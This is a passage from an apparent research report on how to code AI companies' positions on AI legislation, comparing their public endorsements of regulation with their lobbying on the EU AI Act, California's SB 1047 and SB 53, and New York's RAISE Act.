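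Positions are easier to code in Illinois, where anyone can file a *witness slip* before a committee hearing. This is an online form that asks for the organization the filer represents and whether it is a proponent, an opponent or has no position on the merits. The legislature publishes the slips, so researchers can see which side each organization took for each hearing. However, the form has no option for a conditional position. A company that would accept a bill if its audit requirement were removed has to file as an opponent or as having no position. Slips can also apply to a particular amendment, so a company that files as an opponent may not oppose the bill itself.

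The EU spreads information on lobbying over several records. Lobbying organizations sign up to its *Transparency Register*, where they give a range for their yearly spending and list the proposals they follow and the associations they belong to. They don't have to say what they want from a proposal. European Commissioners and senior officials publish their meetings with lobbyists, and so do members of the European Parliament, although for most of the AI Act's passage the Parliament required this only of members with a leading role on a bill. A typical meeting entry has a date, the participants and a few words on the subject, such as "AI Act", which could refer to a request to strengthen the law or to weaken it.

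Freedom-of-information requests can reveal what companies asked officials for. EU citizens and residents can request documents held by EU institutions, including lobbyists' position papers and meeting minutes, though officials may withhold passages to protect commercial interests. TIME used such a request to obtain a white paper that OpenAI had sent to EU officials. These papers are unusually good evidence because companies write them for officials rather than the public. But researchers see only what someone requested, so a company that nobody investigated can look more consistent than one that journalists pursued.

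Congress is exempt from the US Freedom of Information Act, so researchers have no comparable way to obtain a company's private letters to senators. A company might therefore seem to contradict its public statements more often in Brussels than in Washington only because more of its private correspondence with Brussels officials has become public.

Published letters to legislators are the best source for a company's reasons. The coder should record each letter's date, signatory, bill version and requested changes, and classify the letter by those changes rather than by its tone. For example, a letter that welcomes a bill but asks legislators to remove every enforceable duty should not be coded as support.

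### A five-point scale

California's labels are a good basis for a scale that can also take in letters, testimony and witness slips.

| Code | Position | What qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | Support | The company asks lawmakers to pass the bill as it stands |
| +1 | Support if amended | The company promises support once lawmakers make named changes |
| 0 | Neutral or silent | The company declares itself neutral, or has no recorded position |
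| −1 | Oppose unless amended | The company opposes the bill but would stop once lawmakers make named changes |
| −2 | Oppose | The company asks lawmakers to reject the bill, or the governor to veto it |

The codes only indicate order. Nobody has shown that the step from +1 to +2 is as large as the step from −1 to 0, so averages of the codes are somewhat suspect.

A company may request the same changes under "support if amended" as under "oppose unless amended", but only the second label commits it to opposing the bill if lawmakers change nothing. On SB 1047, Anthropic chose the first and Google the second. Meta registered "concerns", which is not on the scale, so the coder has to read the letter. A score of −1 is reasonable if the company criticizes the bill, asks for changes and promises nothing in return.

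The coder should change −1 to −2 (plain opposition) if a company will drop its opposition to a state bill only when Congress regulates instead, or if its requested changes would leave no binding duty in the bill. This applies whatever label the company chose. The coder should note each recoding, because people may reasonably disagree about which duties a bill could lose and still be binding.

Researchers should tag declared neutrality and silence separately, even though both score zero. A company that declares neutrality has made a decision, but silence may mean indifference, a preference for letting an association argue on its behalf, or opposition in meetings that left no public record. A third tag can mark silence on a bill that appears in the company's own lobbying disclosures. Researchers can then score predictions with and without the silent pairs to see whether the result changes.

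Every code also needs a date and a bill version. A company that opposes a bill in April, wins amendments in July and supports it in August has three codes. The last records the company's final position, but the earlier ones show whether its conditions affected what it did.

### Whose position is it?

Lobbying by *trade associations* is the hardest to attribute to a company. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, recorded TechNet's opposition to California's SB 53 in Google's entry on the bill. It recorded Meta as opposing New York's RAISE Act through Tech:NYC, the AI Alliance and the Computer & Communications Industry Association.

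These attributions are plausible, but the method doesn't generalize well. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also belong to Tech:NYC, so attributing its position to every member would turn one letter into four cases of corporate opposition. If an association opposed a bill that a member had publicly endorsed, the method would also count that member as an opponent.

A stricter rule is to attribute an association's position to a member only if the company signed the letter, publicly adopted the position, or answered questions about its own view by referring people to the association. A company's own position on the bill always takes priority. In all other cases the member is recorded as silent, and a separate column records that an association it belongs to took a side. That column should also include any founding role. Meta, for example, launched the AI Alliance with IBM in 2023, so it is more closely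 tied to the group's positions than a member that only pays dues.

This rule would classify Google as silent on SB 53. That probably understates its opposition, since one reason to pay an association is that it can oppose a popular bill without any member's name on the letter. No rule will be right for every company, so a practical approach is to score the predictions twice, once with association positions attributed to members and once without. If endorsements seem to predict support under only one rule, the finding reflects the choice of rule rather than the companies' behavior.

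*Campaign money* raises the same problem with much larger sums. A super PAC is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest AI network of this kind, favours light regulation. Public First backs candidates who want more safeguards. Meta set up its own committees in 2025, including the American Technology Excellence Project and one for California, each with a reported budget of tens of millions of dollars.

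Totals for the industry vary with who counts as a donor. In April, Issue One put the figure at more than $190 million. In July, Quartz (2026) reported that the industry had committed at least $265 million. In September, Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counted over $180 million from AI developers and a few executives and investors. Its list of donors includes both Anthropic and the funders of Leading the Future, who want different laws, so this total does not show which laws the money supported either.

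Federal Election Commission filings have one advantage over lobbying reports, since a super PAC must state whether each expenditure supports or opposes a candidate. But this disclosure shows only its position on the candidate, who may have views on hundreds of subjects.

The June 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district was the race that came closest to a vote on a bill. Alex Bores, the state assemblyman who wrote the RAISE Act, lost to Micah Lasher. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) used election records to analyse the two big networks' spending. According to the summary of his results in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), the networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million (42 per cent) to support or oppose Bores.

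That $21.3 million came from both sides. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) reports that groups affiliated with Anthropic spent about $10 million to help Bores, including $3 million that Public First Action gave to a PAC backing him. If Earle and Sledge counted the same expenditures, which isn't certain, the two sides spent nearly equal amounts. Someone who saw only the combined figure might conclude that the AI industry had spent $21.3 million to defeat a regulator.

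Earle also reports that Anthropic gave Public First Action $40 million in two donations. That is more than eleven times the $3.53 million the company reported for federal lobbying in the first half of the year, so a study that used only lobbying reports would miss most of Anthropic's political spending. The $40 million figure comes from a newspaper, while Sledge's totals come from election records.

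Leading the Future needs different treatment because, by Sledge's account, much of its money came from an OpenAI executive and from investors in OpenAI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is among the donors in Campaign Legal Center's study. Attributing his gifts to OpenAI would make the company's conduct look contradictory, because in the first half of 2026 it supported Illinois's SB 315 while the network attacked the legislator who wrote New York's milder law. We can't tell from the records whether OpenAI was working against itself, Brockman and the company wanted different things, or OpenAI supported the Illinois bill for reasons that had little to do with liking regulation.

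Gifts from a company's treasury should therefore count as its own conduct, and executives' personal gifts should not. Personal gifts go in a separate column, with a note if the executive also runs the company's policy work or has described the gift as serving the company's interests. Neither kind of gift changes a code on the five-point scale unless the recipient campaigned on a particular bill, because the scale measures positions on specific texts and a donation to a group that favours safeguards is evidence only of a general attitude.

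Election filings also do not always show where money ended up. Sledge found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, a practice that a watchdog group says breaks disclosure rules. The networks' later spending is even harder to connect with any bill, because only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct expenditures went to contested general-election races. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans these PACs backed lost. Public First called the result "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", although its own largest known backer is an AI company. None of this affects the coding, since a candidate's loss does not change what the donor wanted.

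### Support that arrives late

A company's position should count only if the company took it before the governor signed or vetoed the bill, because until then the position could still affect the bill. The legislature's final vote is usually too early a cut-off. A governor can veto a bill that has passed, as Gavin Newsom did with SB 1047, and a letter urging a veto is as much lobbying as a letter to a committee. In New York, the text itself can also change after the vote, as the RAISE Act's did.

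Positions taken between the final vote and the signature count, but they should carry a "late" tag because the company may expect the bill to become law anyway. Meta's description of SB 53 as a step in the right direction is one example. Anthropic endorsed the same bill on 8 September 2025, while the legislature was still considering it, so its endorsement should be scored +2 without the tag.

A company's praise for a bill after it is signed gets no code. It may still be worth recording as a new endorsement, because it could predict the company's conduct on the next bill. Later attempts to weaken the law, such as lobbying for federal preemption, also belong to a new company–bill pair.

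### Where coders disagree

Published codings of the same companies conflict. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) has an appendix of supporters and opponents of SB 1047, which lists OpenAI as a supporter. But OpenAI had opposed the bill in a letter dated 21 August, and the paper is dated October.

The table's OpenAI entry is almost certainly an error, and the pair should be coded −2. The only evidence given for the entry is a shortened web link with no title, so readers can't see what the source was. The mistake may come from an article in The Hill, listed in the paper's references, about AI employees who supported SB 1047. OpenAI employees could support the bill while the company opposed it. Or the authors may have treated general concern about AI risk as support for the bill. Their evidence for the Center for AI Safety, another supporter in the table,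 is a link to that group's general statement on AI risk. The table also calls Scott Wiener "Anthony" and lists Nancy Pelosi, a member of the House, as a senator.

Both coders had a reasonable case in the disagreement over SB 53. The Future of Life Institute recorded "No public stance" for OpenAI, whereas AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks the companies' conduct on safety, recorded opposition. Both codings seem to be based on one letter, in which OpenAI asked Newsom to harmonize California's rules with federal and international ones. The letter didn't mention SB 53 by name. The Institute quoted from it but classified it under preemption of state laws.

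The Institute recorded Elon Musk's post on X supporting SB 1047 under xAI, the company he runs, while Chun and colleagues listed him separately as an entrepreneur. The rule for personal gifts doesn't fully fit public statements, because a chief executive's statement on a bill that would regulate the company is usually the closest thing the company has to a position. Coding xAI as a supporter therefore seems right, with a tag to show that the company itself filed nothing. Brockman's donations are different because OpenAI had its own recorded positions.

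There is a milder conflict over how to classify Anthropic's final view of SB 1047. Its chief executive wrote that the amended bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, but did not ask the governor to sign it. Chun and colleagues counted this as support, and the Institute called it "cautious support". On the five-point scale it is closer to a 0 with a favourable note, because +2 requires a request to pass the bill and the company was no longer asking for amendments.

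Cohen's kappa treats all of these disagreements alike, although confusing support with opposition is far worse than confusing neutrality with mild support. A weighted version takes the distance into account:

κ_w = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average number of steps between two coders' answers, and Dₑ is the average expected by chance. If two coders working on 20 pairs differ by 0.4 steps on average, against 1.6 by chance (again, invented numbers), κ_w is 0.75. In a sample this small, one careless entry can make a decent coding scheme look less reliable than it is. If one coder also swaps support for opposition, as in the OpenAI entry, on a pair where the two had agreed, that adds four steps and raises the average difference to 0.6. κ_w then falls to about 0.63, assuming chance disagreement stays the same.

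For OpenAI and SB 53, −1 is probably the best code. The bill was the main proposal before the legislature that would have added the kind of state requirements OpenAI objected to, and the company asked California to align with other frameworks rather than to abandon the subject. A coder who requires a letter to name the bill would enter 0 instead. The choice matters because OpenAI had said in 2024 that rules for the most advanced models should be federal. That condition correctly predicted opposition to a state bill a year later if the code is −1, but not if it is 0.

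## The EU AI Act: public calls for rules and private requests for changes

European lawmakers were still rewriting the AI Act when Altman, Google and Microsoft published their endorsements in May 2023, so it was the first binding bill on which anyone could compare those endorsements with the companies' lobbying. Critics also accused OpenAI of hypocrisy over the Act, based largely on a white paper it wrote eight months before Altman's Senate testimony.

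### Why the high-risk label mattered

The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. *AI Act*, a guide on the Commission's website, describes the law's four levels of risk. The law bans some practices, such as social scoring. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk uses, which include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan. Chatbots and other limited-risk systems mainly have to make clear to people that they are dealing with AI, and most other software has no new duties.

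These risk levels depend on what people use a system for, which works badly for a general-purpose model. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI was selling in 2022, could write advertisements or rank job applicants. Lawmakers could regulate the employer who used it to rank applicants, or they could treat GPT-3 itself as high-risk because some employer might use it that way. The second option would have required OpenAI to meet requirements on transparency, traceability and human oversight even if most customers only wanted advertisements.

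Google and Microsoft argued that the rules should apply to the customers who use their AI. In an open letter, Microsoft told the Czech government, which chaired the member states' talks in late 2022, that it saw "no need" for a section on general-purpose AI. Competition Policy International's *Big Tech Calls On EU Not To Regulate General Purpose Artificial Intelligence* quotes the letter. At a meeting in March 2023, Microsoft asked the Commission to focus regulation on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology". The minutes appear in *Byte by byte* (2023), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying.

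There is a good case for this position, because an employer knows that it is ranking applicants, whereas a model's developer may have thousands of customers and little idea what most of them are doing. But the employer can't inspect the training data or retrain the model if it proves biased, and is often a much smaller business than the developer. Google and Microsoft stood to gain from this position, because regulating the customer would have spared them obligations for the models they were developing.

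### What businesses said before there was a bill

From February to June 2020, the year before it proposed the Act, the Commission asked the public what binding rules should contain. In *AI Regulation in the European Union*, Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023) analysed the responses. They excluded private citizens, organizations outside the EU and anonymous respondents, which reduced the sample from 1,216 responses to 505. Companies and business associations had sent 201 of these.

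Six of the questions asked how important mandatory requirements were on training data, record-keeping, information about a system's purpose, accuracy, human oversight, and liability and safety. Tallberg and colleagues averaged each respondent's answers into a score from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important). Their estimate for businesses was 4.18, compared with 4.54 for academic institutions, 4.72 for NGOs and 4.76 for everyone else, a group that included trade unions and public authorities. Technology businesses scored 4.06 and other businesses 4.22, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

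Businesses generally supported binding requirements, though less strongly than other groups, and in written comments they objected to the possible burdens. The Computer & Communications Industry Association warned that strict liability would have "a chilling effect on innovation", and another association, Digital Europe, wanted to "avoid burdensome requirements". It was already common for businesses to support regulation while complaining about its burdens three years before Altman, Walker and Smith did so, which made the same position from another company in 2023 very little help in predicting its later lobbying.

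The scores don't provide a base rate for opposition, however. Respondents rated general ideas rather than a specific bill, and they faced no consequences for calling a requirement very important. They were also self-selected, and Tallberg and colleagues are cautious about generalizing beyond them. None of the six questions asked who should be responsible for a general-purpose model, which became the main dispute for AI developers.

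### OpenAI's white paper

Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022, the first such meeting. Perrigo (2023) reported on the official record, which TIME obtained through a freedom-of-information request, in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. OpenAI's staff were "concerned that general purpose AI systems would be included as high-risk systems". A Commission source told Perrigo that the company "did not tell us what good regulation should look like".

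Three months later, OpenAI wrote a seven-page white paper for Commission and Council officials. The company applauded the EU for attempting comprehensive legislation and said the Act would be "a key mechanism" for making AI tools safe, then asked for four changes.

| Draft provision | OpenAI's request | What the European Parliament adopted in June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| A general-purpose provider that forbids high-risk uses is exempt, unless it has reason to expect misuse | Exempt providers that forbid high-risk uses, periodically assess misuse and take reasonable measures against it | No presumption that general-purpose systems are high-risk; a shorter list of duties for "foundation models" |
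| Systems are high-risk if people could mistake their text for a human's | Drop this and rely on the Act's transparency rules | Provision absent |
| Providers need a new assessment after any "substantial modification" | Exempt changes made for safety | No change reported by Perrigo |
| High-risk uses include advertising vacancies and assessing students | Cover only systems that materially affect someone's prospects | Exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions or have no material effect on them |

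The first request included a fair criticism of the draft. A provider would lose its exemption if it had reason to expect misuse, so it could keep the exemption by not looking for misuse. OpenAI warned that this would encourage companies to "turn a blind eye to potential risks".

Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now told Perrigo that the white paper amounted to "trust us to self-regulate", and that OpenAI boasted about its safety practices but refused to accept them as a legal minimum. OpenAI's replacement wording partly meets this objection, because a provider that skipped the misuse assessments would have lost its exemption. But the wording required only "reasonable" measures, which is a vague standard, and a provider that met it would have avoided the high-risk duties altogether. OpenAI also supported a quicker process for adding newly discovered high-risk uses to the law,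 and one for removing uses that had proved safe.

"They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights said of OpenAI. This is largely true of three of the four requests, but Google and Microsoft had also pressed for lighter duties on large AI providers. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, those two companies had more meetings with members of the European Parliament in 2023 than OpenAI, which had seven. The documents can't show whose arguments persuaded lawmakers. The June 2023 version was also only Parliament's opening position for negotiations with the member states, although Perrigo calls it the final text.

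OpenAI replied that policymakers had requested the white paper, that it had commented on the draft as it then stood, and that the Act had since "evolved substantially". A spokesperson added that OpenAI supported the separate category for foundation models.

The white paper is hard to place on the five-point scale because OpenAI neither promised support nor threatened opposition. OpenAI praised the bill, and the changes it requested would have left binding duties on systems that make decisions about people, so +1 seems a better fit than −1.

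### Which came first

Altman testified in May 2023, eight months after OpenAI sent the white paper, so the paper's requests can't be used to test whether his testimony predicted later lobbying. They show what OpenAI already wanted when he spoke. About nine months also separated the requests from Altman's speeches on his world tour in the spring of 2023, although Perrigo's contrast between them makes the public and private positions look simultaneous.

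OpenAI wrote the white paper much earlier than the Commission reference stamp on an online copy suggests. The stamp is dated 11 May 2023, five days before the hearing, and only the paper's references to drafts of mid-2022 show that it is older. The Future of Life Institute's table of companies' lobbying lists OpenAI's efforts under 2023, as concerning "foundation models like GPT-4", but the white paper was about GPT-3, since GPT-4 did not come out until March 2023. The table also lists OpenAI as pushing to delay transparency requirements and limit liability. Neither request is in the white paper or in Perrigo's article, and OpenAI wanted to rely on the Act's transparency rules.

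The white paper is more useful as an early statement of OpenAI's conditions. A reader in 2022 would have expected the company to resist strict duties on general-purpose models, but not to propose licensing the most capable ones. OpenAI may have changed its mind as its models improved. Or it may have held both views all along, since Altman told the Senate he didn't want licences for models as capable as those of 2023.

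### From the testimony to the final law

About a week after the hearing, Altman told reporters in London that he had "a lot" of criticisms of the Act and that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't comply. He soon retreated, saying the company had no plans to leave. The Act was milder in one respect than his proposal to senators, because it contained no licence that a regulator could revoke. But it would have applied to the products OpenAI was already selling, which his proposed licences would not have covered.

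Parliament's June version required developers of foundation models to show how they had dealt with foreseeable risks. Developers of generative models also had to publish a summary of their copyrighted training data. Corporate Europe Observatory used Swedish freedom-of-information law to obtain the documents that companies sent to governments during the negotiations that followed. These documents are much better evidence than the white paper for testing the 2023 endorsements, although they come mainly from Google, Microsoft and Meta.

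In early September, Google asked for rules covering "only the most capable foundation models", and only when they were deployed for high-risk uses. Microsoft wanted negotiators to remove references to independent experts and to exempt models that were not on the market. Google, Microsoft and Meta all opposed the copyright summary. Meta sent governments a 134-page table laid out like the negotiators' working document, with its own proposed wording in the column for the final agreement.

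By October the negotiators were discussing a stricter tier for "very capable foundation models", with regular checks by outside experts. Microsoft wrote on 13 October that the Act should focus "only on the most capable category of models". A few days later Google asked negotiators to reject the tier, which it compared to regulating the details of how a car is made instead of running crash tests. The comparison somewhat undermines Google's case, because a crash test examines the car itself before anyone decides how to use it.

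Resistance from European governments nearly ended the talks over foundation models. In November, France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for these models (Reuters, in Inquirer Technology, *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation*, 2023). Their plan had no penalties at first (Euractiv, 2023). The three governments argued that "the inherent risks lie in the application of AI systems" (quoted in TechInformed). Microsoft had made the same argument in March.

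Two European developers, France's Mistral AI and Germany's Aleph Alpha, stood to benefit. Mistral, founded that May, had raised €105 million within four weeks, and Aleph Alpha had recently raised $500 million. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had advised Mistral from its founding, called the proposed duties "counterproductive" and helped organize an open letter against them from 150 European companies. This makes it plausible that Mistral influenced the French position, but France also had its own reasons to want a national AI industry. A government's position, like a trade association's, should count as a company's only if the company adopted it.

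The final law imposed binding duties on general-purpose models, with stricter ones for the most powerful, so the three governments did not get self-regulation. Codes kept a smaller role as a way for companies to show that they were complying.

### The Code of Practice

Independent experts wrote the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to developers of the most advanced models. Companies that sign get less paperwork and more legal certainty, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show in another way that they do.

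Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is weak evidence that a company supports regulation, because the Act was already law and signing was the easier way to comply with it. Lobbying on the code's drafts is more informative. In early 2025, Meta's chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on whether it would take part, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*.

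Kroet (2025) reported 26 early signatories of the Code on 1 August, among them Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. By September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 full signatories, including these seven companies and Anthropic. OpenAI soon cited its signature in its letter about California's rules. The Decoder reported that Google signed but remained "concerned" that the Act and the Code "risk slowing Europe's development and deployment of AI". Google's objections included delays in approving products, demands to reveal trade secrets and requirements that went beyond EU copyright law.

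xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and accused the rest of the Code of "overreach", according to TechInformed. This fits Musk's support for SB 1047, which was also about safety. Meta refused to sign any of it, saying that the Code restricted innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path". Its refusal says more about its views than Google's signature does about Google's, because Meta gave up an easier way to comply.

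### Delay and simplification

OpenAI had already asked for a broader rethink in its EU Economic Blueprint of April 2025. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, called on policymakers to "reset and rethink their current approach to regulating AI", as quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Regulations*. That wording is broad enough to cover anything from minor simplification to repeal. OpenAI still supported the Act while asking for streamlined and coordinated rules, according to heise online's *OpenAI writes economic blueprint for the EU*.

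In November 2025, as the Commission prepared to postpone parts of the Act, Fortune reported that Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, had complained about the Act's broad definitions of high-risk AI. Parliament passed the resulting amendments in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The member states approved them on 29 June. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but will now start in December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those built into products. The EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, explains in *Artificial Intelligence* that machinery no longer falls directly under the Act.

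In 2022 and 2023, the large developers argued that the strictest duties should fall on whoever applied a model to a risky use. The EU later postponed those duties but kept the separate duties on general-purpose models on schedule. The delay helped Google and Microsoft, which also sell applications, much more than it helped companies that only supplied models.

Campaigners and officials give different reasons for the change. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl said the wider package of digital amendments resulted largely from lobbying by technology companies, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre. The Council cites two reports on European competitiveness and a request from national leaders in 2024. SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance* puts EU lobbying spending by Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft at more than €35 million in 2025, but this covers all technology rules,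 so it doesn't establish whether lobbying caused the change.

*Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) reports that even after the delay, industry said EU deregulation was moving too slowly. OpenAI was more positive. In *Advancing responsible AI across Europe*, published on 31 July 2026, the company said it had contributed to and endorsed two EU codes, one on general-purpose models and the other on labelling AI-generated content. It also said that rules "must be pragmatic, proportionate and risk-based". These conditions are as open to interpretation as Altman's wish not to slow American industry.

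### Which conditions matched

The table compares the conditions each company had set by July 2023 with what it asked for in Europe afterwards.

| Company | Earlier condition that matched a later request | Later conduct that the conditions did not predict |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Harmony with existing laws, and no slowing of industry (elastic), matched its 2025 call for streamlined rules | The threat to leave Europe |
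| Google | High risk defined by application matched its September 2023 request; protection of trade secrets matched its objections to the Act and Code | Opposition to the copyright summary; complaints about an application-based list of high-risk uses |
| Microsoft | Strict rules only for highly capable models matched its October 2023 paper | Opposition to independent experts and the copyright summary |
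| Meta | Freedom to release model weights matched its request to exempt open-source models | Refusal of the whole Code; complaints about high-risk definitions; opposition to the copyright summary |
| Anthropic | No recorded request to compare | None recorded |

Google's conditions predicted its requests best, but according to the Future of Life Institute, it had already been making the same argument to EU institutions in 2022. Google's May 2023 white paper would therefore have helped mainly forecasters who didn't know about that lobbying. The complaint by Google's parent company that the Act defined high-risk uses too broadly is harder to reconcile with the white paper, because the Act's list is organized by application, as Google had wanted.

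Corporate Europe Observatory regards Microsoft's October paper as a tactical response to inside information, because Microsoft wrote it four days before the press reported on the new tier. Microsoft may well have had a tip, but Smith had proposed strict rules for a small number of highly capable models five months earlier. His blueprint predicted the October position better than Microsoft's March meeting with the Commission did. It predicted Microsoft's view of outside experts less well, since Smith had wanted them to help test the most capable models. Microsoft could reply that Parliament's version required independent experts for a wider range of models than Smith had in mind.

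The Future of Life Institute dates Meta's lobbying for open-source exemptions to 2022 and 2023, so some of it probably came before the company released Llama 2 and defended openness in July 2023. Only requests made after that date can show whether Meta's public position predicted its lobbying. OpenAI's most specific condition, that licences should apply only to future models, was never tested because the Act doesn't license models.

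The Institute found no public information about any lobbying by Anthropic on the Act. Anthropic may not have asked for anything, or nobody may have requested its correspondence with the Commission. Anthropic did sign the Code, whose safety chapter has roughly the scope that Amodei recommended to the Senate, but signing a finished code isn't a request to change a law.

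## California's SB 1047: what happened when conditions were partly met

Senator Wiener rewrote much of SB 1047 in August 2024, while companies were still taking positions on it. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had sent lawmakers a list of the changes it wanted. Researchers can therefore compare what Anthropic asked for with what it got, and see whether its position changed.

### What the bill required

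Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. The April version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and any other model likely to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much computation. Before training, the developer had to decide whether it could rule out a "hazardous capability", such as making a mass-casualty weapon much easier to build. A developer that ruled this out had to certify it, under penalty of perjury, to a new agency, the Frontier Model Division. Any other developer had to write a safety protocol, be able to shut the model down, and hold off on training if an unreasonable risk remained.

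By June the bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train, or to large modifications of such models. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that the most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth of the computing power needed to qualify, so the bill's duties would have applied mostly to later models. The duties were meant to prevent "critical harms", chiefly mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from weapons, cyberattacks or a model acting with little human oversight.

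The table compares the committee's June version with the final text, which is in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). Fine-tuning means training an existing model further.

| Feature | June version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million; also covered models that someone fine-tunes with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations | The same, but the fine-tuning must also cost over $10 million |
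| Safety standard | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" to avoid unreasonable risk |
| Shutdown | Ability to stop training, the model, and modified copies the developer controls | The same, but only for models the developer controls |
| Audits | Certificate from a state-accredited auditor, from 2028 | Yearly independent audit with a published report, from 2026 |
| Oversight | Frontier Model Division under a five-member board | Existing Government Operations Agency with a nine-member board |
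| Fines | Up to 10 per cent of the model's development cost, then 30 per cent | Up to 10 per cent of its computing cost, then 30 per cent, and only after harm or an imminent threat |

For a model that cost $100 million in computing power, the largest fine would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. The attorney general could also have sought damages, or a court order before any harm occurred. Developers would have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, protect whistleblowers, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model.

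Most of the August changes favoured developers. Calvin writes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that Wiener also removed the penalty of perjury and a rule on uniform pricing. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, and had reason to present the amendments as generous, but neither provision is in the final text. He also lists changes in the other direction, including binding rules for auditors in place of voluntary guidance.

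### The companies' grounds

OpenAI opposed the bill six days after Wiener announced the amendments. It thanked his staff for several months of discussions but didn't propose any changes to the text. It thought states should deal with issues such as hiring bias, deepfakes and data centre construction, and compared AI with the telephone and the internet, which it said were regulated mainly at the federal level. Only federal rules would have satisfied the company, so its position scores −2 on the five-point scale.

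Altman's 2023 conditions would not have led anyone to expect OpenAI's letter opposing SB 1047. He had wanted the strictest rules to apply only to models more capable than those of the time, and the bill largely did that. He had also asked for independent audits, which the bill required, and protection for small firms, which the $100 million threshold mostly provided. The bill required no licence and imposed no fixed pause. The final text yielded to any federal law that preempted it, as every state law must, and required the state's safety guidance to be consistent with federal guidance. Of Altman's conditions, his loosely defined concern about slowing American industry best matches OpenAI's letter.

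Google took an "oppose unless amended" position, which left room for a deal. In a letter to lawmakers quoted in The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), Google said the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google also warned of fragmented regulation and wanted the state to align with federal efforts.

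Google's 2023 white paper did predict opposition. Google had wanted lawmakers to define high risk by a system's application, but SB 1047 used training compute and cost. Google had also asked for a chance to correct violations. The April text excused some good-faith errors if the developer reported them within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model. The final text dropped this provision but let developers redact trade secrets, as Google had wanted. The bill therefore failed two of Google's checkable conditions and met a third, but the objections that reporters and the Institute highlighted were about fragmentation and California's competitiveness.

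Meta's reasons matched its earlier position more closely. In 2023 it had implied that developers must stay free to release model weights. Its June 2024 letter complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Meta also said the bill would make companies meet testing standards "that don't exist". Critics quoted in Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* feared that liability would discourage open-weight releases. A developer can't recall weights once strangers have downloaded them, so it would have to judge before release how people might use them.

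The final bill partly met Meta's condition. It did not require developers to get a licence before release or to be able to shut down other people's copies, but they still had to take reasonable care over what some modified copies might do. Meta declined to discuss the August amendments. A week before the bill was amended, Meta's state policy manager had called SB 1047 "a really hard bill to red line and fix", according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). The remark suggests that Meta did not expect amendments to gain its support, although it had registered only "concerns".

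Microsoft would have been the most revealing case, because Smith had proposed in 2023 that data centre operators identify their customers in some circumstances, and SB 1047 required this. In a passage on the industry's opposition, The Markup mentions lengthy letters from Microsoft, Google and Meta, but reports only that all three said little about whistleblowers. CalMatters (2024) named Google, Meta and OpenAI among the opponents when the bill passed, but not Microsoft. These reports don't establish Microsoft's position, so the case should stay out of any tally until a coder has read its letter.

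xAI's Elon Musk supported the bill in late August. He called it "a tough call" but thought California "should probably pass" it, in a post quoted by the Future of Life Institute, and said he had advocated AI regulation for more than 20 years. In 2023 he had signed an open letter asking AI developers to pause the training of the most powerful models for six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if they refused. SB 1047 was much milder than that, and Musk had not insisted on federal rules, so his support was what his record would have led people to expect.

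### Anthropic's fifteen requests

Anthropic's case comes closest to testing whether meeting a company's conditions wins its support. In a letter of 23 July to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) gave its position as "support if amended". It wanted large developers to publish a safety protocol and tell the truth about it, without the state dictating the protocol's contents. Under its proposal, a developer would share liability for a catastrophe if a poor protocol had contributed to it.

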